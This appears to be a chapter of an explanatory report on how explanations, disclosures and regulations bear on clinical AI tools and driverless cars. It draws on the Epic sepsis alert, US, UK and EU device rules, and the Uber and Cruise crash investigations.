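The alerts also look worse when researchers count every score instead of every patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours. They did not test whether the new model saves lives.

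Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, by recording its scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. It also depended heavily on which patients they counted. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so ranking them low could raise the overall AUC. An AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states who the patients were and what counted as a case.

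### The rule on source attributes

From January 2025, American developers had to disclose this kind of information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, and more than 96% of them use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

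The rule covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to make a prediction or recommendation in support of a decision, so it applied to simple regressions as well as neural networks. For each one, developers had to provide 31 facts called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them in plain words:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
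- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

The agency also called this a "model card", a common name for a short standard document describing a model. Almost nothing on the list concerns why the model gives a patient a particular score.

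Developers had to make the attributes available to a limited set of identified users at each customer, not to the public, as Healthcare Dive explains. They also had to manage the risks of their tools and publish a summary of how they did so. The duty applied to tools that came with the certified software. If a hospital bought a model elsewhere and ran it through its records system, the records company did not have to describe it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024).

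Hospitals needed better documentation for the models they used. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) collected 220 items that developers should report under published guidelines. They checked the documents for 12 models that hospitals used, all from a single vendor, and found that the median model's documents covered 39% of the items that applied. The documents often lacked information on outside testing and fairness.

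Evidence that hospitals used the new disclosures is much harder to find. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis models without testing them locally, but that does not show whether anyone opened a model card first.

### The removal of the rule

In December 2025, the agency proposed to drop the model-card requirement as part of HTI-5, a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency wanted to drop the cards partly because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful and partly because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The agency also argued that lighter rules would cut developers' costs and bring more competitors into the market.

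Critics replied that few other safeguards would remain. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but some of the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. Supporters of the cards had meant them to help hospitals understand a tool's limits before installing it.

The agency finalized HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. It removed 14 criteria instead of the planned 34, but it did remove the source attributes and the duty to manage risk. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the changes take effect in late December, with some following on January 1, 2027. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the projected saving for the whole rule, which does not show what the model cards cost. Developers may still publish the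 information, and hospitals can ask for it in their contracts. Tools that count as medical devices must still meet the FDA's separate requirements.

The benefit was unproven, as the agency said, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed to remove it, which left little time to study its effects. A fair test would have compared how often hospitals rejected, retuned or switched off a model with and without the card.

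### What a hospital needed to know

The sepsis case partly supports both sides, because Epic had disclosed its accuracy figures but hospitals still could not tell how the alert would perform. The table shows what each kind of information revealed about the first model.

| Information | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Factors behind a score | Which of the patient's data the model had used |
| Developer's accuracy figure | An AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three health systems |
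| How the developer measured it | Sepsis identified from billing codes, in patients from 2013 to 2015 |
| Test at Michigan | An AUC of 0.63, with two-thirds of sepsis cases missed |

The list of factors described the model accurately and reached people who could have changed the threshold or turned off the alert, but it failed because nobody could recognize the fault from it. An accuracy figure is easier to act on, but it measures performance on the patients and under the definition that the developer chose. The information in the third row is the most useful thing a developer can add, because it gives a hospital reason to doubt that the figure will apply to its own patients.

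Only the test measured what happened at Michigan. As with the COVID-19 X-ray models, such a test doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. The hospital records the scores, waits to see which patients develop sepsis, discards any scores from after sepsis began, and compares the rest with the outcomes. Ideally, it also discards scores from after doctors first ordered tests or antibiotics, since they learn little from a warning at that point.

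This takes staff who can define sepsis in the records and analyse the results. In an editorial published with the Michigan study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work. A hospital that can't afford them has to rely on results from elsewhere. To judge whether those results apply, it needs to know who the patients were and how the testers counted sepsis cases.

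## A cancer treatment tool and what medical regulators accept

If a model counts as a medical device, its maker must meet a regulator's rules before any hospital can buy it. The rules in most countries predate modern AI and include little about explanations. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been working out what to require. One of its test cases was OncoFlow, a tool that suggests treatments for cancer patients.

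OncoFlow took part in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA and developers test products together to find where the existing rules are unclear. The pilot received about 40 applications, and four products had completed it when it ended in March 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the pilot.

In British hospitals, specialists from several fields meet to decide how to treat each cancer patient. OncoFlow uses two models to prepare a case for this meeting. The first reads the patient's scan and pathology reports and fills in a structured summary, with entries such as the tumour's size and whether the cancer has spread. The second compares the summary with treatment guidelines and suggests options. If the first model misses that the cancer has spread, the second can suggest the wrong treatment even if it follows the guidelines perfectly.

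The developers expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and large language models to be more accurate. They tested both on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health, a group of London hospitals. The rule-based software could pick out dates and numbers but could not connect a tumour's characteristics with findings whose wording varied between reports. The best language model was 90% accurate. If that figure applies to individual entries, a ten-entry summary would contain one error on average.

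Rules also failed at matching patients to treatments. For this task, the developers used a language model with retrieval. The software first searches the guidelines, and the model then bases its answer on the passages the software finds. The best version found the relevant British and European guidance with 92% accuracy and matched drug-treatment protocols with 100% accuracy.

### Three kinds of explanation

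On March 18, 2025, the MHRA held a workshop on explanations with people from the health service, government, universities and industry. Participants used OncoFlow to compare three kinds of explanation, and the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarizes their discussion.

An explainability statement describes in plain language what data the system uses and how it reaches its suggestions. The OncoFlow team wrote one with the MHRA's help. Participants thought existing statements often contain too little about how people will use the information, and they suggested a standard template. Such a statement can help a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but it cannot show a doctor that the tool has misread a particular patient's report.

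Displayed reasoning steps show the path from the patient's data to the recommendation, like a flowchart. Participants liked these as a starting point but wanted the display to show when a source was missing. They also worried that a model working only from records would miss what doctors learn by talking to patients, such as their preferences and home circumstances. Reading the steps takes time. Participants expected it to take less time as teams got used to the tool, though that could also happen because people stop reading carefully.

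Like other explanations that language models write, these steps may be unfaithful. A doctor can check the guideline passages that OncoFlow quotes, but quoted sources can also mislead, as they did in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

Feature scores rank inputs by how much they influenced an output. The developers used SHAP and LIME to calculate them. The first model's output depended most on whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body and on HER2 status, which shows whether certain drugs are likely to work. Lymph node involvement and tumour size were among the strongest influences on treatment suggestions. Like the ventilator model's ranking, this one matches what specialists would expect, but it would look the same if the model had read "HER2 negative" as "HER2 positive". Participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME depend on models of their own, which also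 need explaining, and that a statistically important factor may not match the way doctors reason.

The workshop summary also lists the view, from earlier MHRA work, that it is a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. The pneumonia project supports this view for tables of patient data, but OncoFlow's tests do not support it for medical text, where the readable rules were too inaccurate to use.

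The MHRA says that the summary is not a formal policy position. It also calls the workshop findings exploratory, because it had no structured method for analysing them. For the product tests, it did not examine the developers' datasets or technical files.

The pilot also included a survey of 16 clinicians. Twelve of them rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important", and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a short summary. The survey did not test whether these explanations would help clinicians notice a mistake. In the JAMA experiment on biased diagnostic models, accurate heat maps gave clinicians little or no help in doing so.

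### Human review weakens with use

OncoFlow's developers rely on clinicians to catch the software's errors. The software marks uncertain outputs for review, and a doctor makes every decision. Another product in the pilot, a monitoring system called FAMOS, gave the MHRA reason to doubt that such review stays effective over time.

FAMOS tracked how often hospital staff agreed with AI suggestions on chest X-rays. Agreement stayed about the same over time in Leeds but rose in Glasgow. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and they worked normal hours. The MHRA thinks the Glasgow pattern may be automation bias, made worse by tiredness and inexperience. With so few readers, one person could have produced most of the trend, and the analysis was not finished. Agreement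 can also rise for a good reason, if readers learn that the model is usually right.

The second phase of the programme tested seven more products between April 2025 and March 2026. One was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives its precision in real use as 0.989, so about one item in 90 was wrong. Workshop participants expected doctors to check such a reliable tool less carefully over time, and so to miss more of its remaining errors.

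The MHRA concluded that makers should not treat human oversight as a fixed safety control. It suggests watching for changes in how long people spend reviewing an output and how much they edit it. These signs are indirect, since an expert may need only a few seconds to check a note properly. But they are easy to collect and would give a hospital some warning.

Two products that examine microscope slides for cancer offered a different kind of explanation. PANProfiler Colorectal provides measurements of the tissue, such as its tumour composition, with each result. A pathologist can check these measurements against the slide more easily than they can check a heat map.

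The other product, Octopath, counts dividing cells. It found 32% more of them than pathologists did, and a chemical stain suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real. A test that treated the pathologists' count as correct would have scored the extra cells as false alarms. Judging an explanation only by whether it looks right to a pathologist has the same weakness, because the model can seem wrong when the pathologist has missed something.

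The MHRA says that the second report, like the workshop summary, is not formal guidance. Its medical device regulations date from 2002 and do not mention explainability. A national commission is advising the agency on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the FDA regulates a product in the first place. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the four conditions that the software has to meet:

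- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

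The software must meet all four conditions. A model that reads X-rays therefore cannot be exempt, however good its explanations are, and neither can software that advises patients directly.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets these conditions. The agency revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs to allow independent review. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and what is not known.

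Much of this information concerns the evidence behind the software, and a maker could supply it without a feature score or a heat map. It may be more useful to a clinician than either. For example, a doctor who learns that the developers tested a model only on adults has a clear reason not to use it on a child.

The 2026 revision made the exemption easier to get in one respect. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a list of five diagnoses.

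The FDA also removed most of the language that automatically denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, although the National Law Review notes that at least one passage still seems to exclude such software. The agency now considers time pressure and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. Considering time pressure here is sensible, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act cannot review much, however clear the explanation is.

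OncoFlow shows how the test might work. It reads written reports instead of images, advises professionals and quotes the guidelines it relies on, so an American version might qualify. A doctor could check its summary against the original reports and its suggestion against the guideline, but a team with many patients to discuss might not have time.

The exemption's weakness is that software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but the maker does not have to show that clinicians actually do so, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA does not review an exempt product before it goes on sale, so the clinician's check may be the main protection against a bad recommendation. Clinicians will also have less information for that check once the federal requirement to disclose source attributes ends.

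### How opaque devices reach the market

A product that does not qualify for the exemption is a device, and the FDA can authorize it even if nobody can explain its outputs. Many American devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA (2025) says that an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A neural network might therefore be compared with a simple program whose every step an engineer can read.

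The agency acknowledges that AI devices can be hard to understand because many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. In response, it mainly recommends that makers provide more information about the device and its testing. It asks them to describe the inputs and outputs, the intended users and the degree of automation, and to test performance across groups of patients.

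The FDA issued this guidance as a draft on January 7, 2025. Its recommendations would not be binding even if it were finalized, because FDA guidance is not binding unless it cites a law or regulation. The word "should" in these documents means that something is suggested.

The transparency principles that the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024 are also voluntary. The regulators recommend giving users the model's logic when it is available and "easily understood", so the maker of an opaque model can omit it. They also recommend telling users about known failure modes, groups of patients missing from the data and ways to test the device locally. They advise makers to show a warning when it matters, such as during a high-risk step, instead of leaving it in a manual.

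The central evidence for a program that marks possible cancers on a scan is a comparison of its marks with a trusted reference, such as biopsy results. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, gives a similar example in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft says that an evaluation of such a device may focus on whether its output is accurate and clinically useful. For an insulin pump controlled by a model, the evaluation may focus on whether patients do better. Both evaluations can be done without knowing how the model works.

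Regulators have good reason to put performance first, because tests at outside hospitals exposed the faults in the COVID-19 X-ray models and the Epic sepsis alert. Tests at the hospitals that supplied the training data could miss such faults, so asking where the test patients came from is at least as important as asking for an explanation.

British practice is similar. The MHRA notes that many devices already in use, some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable but are acceptable under the existing rules. It concludes that the need for an explanation depends on the device's type, level of risk and intended use.

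### Justification and mitigations in place of an explanation

The technical guide BS/AAMI 34971, published in 2023, gives device makers a way to handle a model they cannot explain. It applies ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to machine learning. Under ISO 14971, a maker lists the ways a device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

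The guide defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand, and it recommends showing each factor's weight where possible. According to the MHRA, if a model is too opaque to explain fully, its maker should justify this and provide appropriate mitigations. OncoFlow's developers could justify using language models by showing that readable rules failed. Their mitigations would include the quoted guidelines, the warnings on uncertain outputs, the doctor's decision and a log that links each recommendation to its source documents.

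SmartGuideline, another product in the pilot, is an example of how a maker can quantify a mitigation. It answers doctors' questions using a language model that searches British clinical guidelines. Its developers asked it and ChatGPT-4o 436 questions, and people checked all the answers. They then scored likelihood and severity and multiplied the two.

| | ChatGPT-4o | SmartGuideline |
|---|---|---|
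| Answers with unsupported or false content | 23 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Questions left unanswered | 3 (0.7%) | 5 (1.1%) |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 2 |
| Severity score | 3 | 1 |
| Risk score | 9 | 2 |

The search step clearly reduced false content, and showing this did not require explaining the language model. The risk score is less convincing. The developers gave false content from SmartGuideline the lowest severity score because they had found none. But severity measures how much harm an error would do if it happened, and a wrong drug dose is equally dangerous however rare it is. With the same severity score as ChatGPT-4o, SmartGuideline would have a risk score of 6.

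Even with no errors found in 436 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.7%, or 70 bad answers in every 10,000. The MHRA recommends monitoring after release because errors like these may be too rare to appear in testing.

This approach is reasonable as long as the mitigations work. A maker can measure the effect of a search step before release, as SmartGuideline's developers did. Review by doctors is harder to rely on, because they may check less carefully after a year than they did in a short test. A maker who uses doctors' review to justify an opaque model ought to show how many errors they catch, and to keep measuring.

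### The international draft

The IMDRF document, N93, is dated April 7, 2026. It is meant to help makers at every stage, from planning a device to withdrawing it. The IMDRF says the document is neither regulation nor guidance, and individual countries can adopt as much of it as they like.

N93 takes its definitions of explainability and interpretability from NIST. But it then restates interpretability as users' ability to understand how the device arrives at its outputs, which is close to NIST's definition of explainability.

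The draft gives clearer practical advice to makers, who should first consider whether they need an AI model or whether fixed rules would do. They may want a simpler model if explanations are critical where the device will be used. If they choose an opaque model, they should weigh its benefits against its risks for the particular users and setting.

N93 also says that the expected level of clinical evaluation "may" be higher for less explainable models. This would be a useful principle, because more testing can reveal faults when there is less explanation to examine. However, the draft does not say how much more evaluation to expect, and the reason it gives is to gain clinicians' trust. Safety would be a better reason, because clinicians can trust a faulty model, as the Michigan participants did, and extra testing can show that they should not.

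The draft also suggests that a device's logs could record any heat maps or leading features along with the inputs, outputs and software version, so that an investigator can later see what the doctor saw. It lists what a device's labelling may need to include, such as performance in different patient groups, the test conditions and how to interpret the output, but the list does not include reasons for individual outputs. The IMDRF warns that complex outputs can slow users down in an emergency if nothing clarifies them.

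### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than the American and British rules by making transparency and human oversight legal duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent assessment before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Makers can usually certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, and devices certified this way are not high-risk under this rule.

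Article 13 of the Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. They must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output. This wording requires makers to document any explanation feature a system has, without clearly requiring every system to have one.

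Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. A hospital must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To prevent harm, an explanation needs a reader who can recognise a fault and has the power to act on it, and these duties cover both. But the trial of trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that a person can know about automation bias and still have it.

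The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Most patients whose doctors use an AI diagnostic device will therefore not have this right.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028. The negotiators also agreed on a start date of December 2, 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses.

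Until then, makers follow the EU's device regulations, which already require clinical evidence, risk management and instructions for use. The AI Act will add duties such as automatic event logs and checks on training data. To avoid duplication, a maker can combine the paperwork for both laws, and the body that assesses the device will check both laws' requirements together. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

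### Which evidence is required

In the table, "accepted" means that a maker can offer the evidence to make up for a missing explanation.

| Evidence | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the device performs safely for its intended use | Required | Devices in the US, UK and EU, with the amount depending on risk |
| Risk analysis and controls | Required | Devices in the US, UK and EU |
| Basis of a recommendation that a professional can review | Required for the exemption | US decision-support software |
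| Human oversight features and event logs | Required from August 2028 | High-risk devices under the EU AI Act |
| Justification and mitigations for an opaque model | Accepted | BS/AAMI 34971 |
| Extra clinical evaluation of a less explainable model | Accepted, and sometimes expected | Draft N93 |
| Heat maps, feature scores or displayed reasoning | Optional | US, UK and EU, though EU instructions will have to describe them if the device has them |
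| Written explainability statement | Optional | UK |
| A model that people can read directly | Optional | US, UK and EU |

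## Two driverless-car crashes and what their records explained

Medical regulators ask for most of their evidence before a device goes on sale. With driverless cars, the most detailed explanations have come after crashes, from data the cars recorded as they drove. Nobody could read such an explanation in time to prevent the crash, so it can only help protect people later. Two crashes show that these records can reveal a lot, but do little to protect anyone while a company withholds the findings.

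### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the data the car had recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to a fraction of a second.

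The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. If an object's class changed, the software ignored its positions from before the change. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

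| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
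| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road the whole time. But the software erased those positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it never predicted that she would walk in front of the car. It also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could only project their path from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

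With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then waited for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software used this second to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over. It did not warn the operator that the second had begun.

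When the second was up, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently.

The lost tracking history probably mattered more than the one-second delay, although the delay is the most shocking of these faults. To avoid hitting Herzberg, the car had to recognize the danger earlier. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began, and Uber had limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under that limit, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

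### What the operator was doing

The records also covered the operator, who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. A camera inside the car showed that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

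She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it near the time of the crash, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

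The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for making inattention likely. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then gave both jobs to one operator. Its supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras inside the cars, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the year before the crash.

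Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

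### What the Tempe record made it possible to fix

The car's forward-facing video alone would have been misleading, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. The software's data show that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In a test at the site under the same lighting, a police officer in the driver's seat could see a person standing near the median from 637 feet away.

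The record was also a more trustworthy explanation than a heat map or a feature score, because the table's entries are the classifications and predictions the driving software itself used. Investigators could therefore follow the error from step to step.

The record doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Uber's engineers could make the car safer without knowing this. They changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, so a wrong classification does less harm. They also let it predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.

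Uber also made changes outside the software. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people back in each car, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

Uber then simulated the crash with newer software. This version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle a person behaving in some other unexpected way, because the engineers already knew what the software had to get right in this crash.

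### San Francisco, October 2023

Five years later, a car with nobody inside made a different mistake. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, one of its cars and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when the light turned green. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

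Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines into one. The table lists the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
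|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, dragging her |
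| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with her underneath |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph because of a safety feature. Cruise's software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a minor collision and keep it in place after a serious one. To tell which kind had happened, the software checked where it had last tracked the object it hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this check could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact and used the response for a minor collision.

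The car's digital map also misplaced the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where the software was trying to stop, but because of the map error the software kept searching for somewhere to pull over. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still even though the software had misjudged the impact.

A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them. The car stopped early because her body was resisting its movement and one wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

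The wheel problem was a useful signal, but the software detected only that the car was moving abnormally and did not connect this to the person the car had just hit. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent and Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agree on most of the facts but draw different lessons from the seconds before the impact. Exponent emphasizes that the Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise car's path and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the Cruise car could have done better at several points.

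While the woman was in its lane, for example, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect that person. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either would get in the way of the Cruise car.

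Exponent's numbers support Koopman on this. The firm calculated that the car could have avoided the woman completely if the software had ordered it to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the software could have taken about two seconds to respond to that first collision and still avoided her. Yet Exponent states in its summary that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. Readers can question this conclusion only because the report includes the timings.

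### What regulators saw and heard

Cruise had much of the explanation within hours. A message on the company's internal emergency channel at 3:45 the next morning said that the car had moved with the woman underneath. At 9:05, staff preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, discussed why it had moved. According to their notes, one of the company's lawyers called the movement the "biggest issue candidly", and an engineer planned to explain, if asked, that the car was designed to pull over after a minor collision.

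More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company's first meetings with regulators that day. Cruise's representatives decided to play a 45-second video and answer any questions about it. They did not plan to mention the dragging themselves.

| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials, October 3 | The full video and a discussion of the dragging |
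| NHTSA, meeting on October 3 | A video that kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, later the same day | The full video, and a written report that left out the dragging |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), meeting on October 3 | A video, with no mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, second written report | No new information |
| Journalists | A shorter video that left out the dragging |

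The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees in the meeting remember playing the full version, though the connection was poor, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which version was played. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging, which it learned of from another government agency.

At the NHTSA meeting, someone said that moving the car would be the worst thing to do while a person was trapped under it. Accounts differ on whether this was the Cruise engineer or an official. The remark probably referred to the rescue, when firefighters wanted the car to stay where it was. But nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the woman underneath, so officials could have left believing that it had not.

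The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse than a bad connection. NHTSA's rules called for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first report, which a company lawyer and the communications director had to approve. The paralegal filed the second after asking colleagues whether there was any news, apparently without a lawyer reviewing it. Cruise first described the dragging in a third report in early November, after GM urged the company to be more complete.

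Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The law firm was not fully independent. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and GM were both its clients, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The lawyers also did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise in the best possible light.

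### The cost of not explaining

Cruise's other driverless cars kept driving in California, with the same response to collisions, until the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise's chief executive had decided against grounding the cars, describing the crash as extremely rare. For three weeks, the people who knew how the car had failed did not use that knowledge to protect other pedestrians. The DMV could have forced them to act, but it learned of the failure from someone else.

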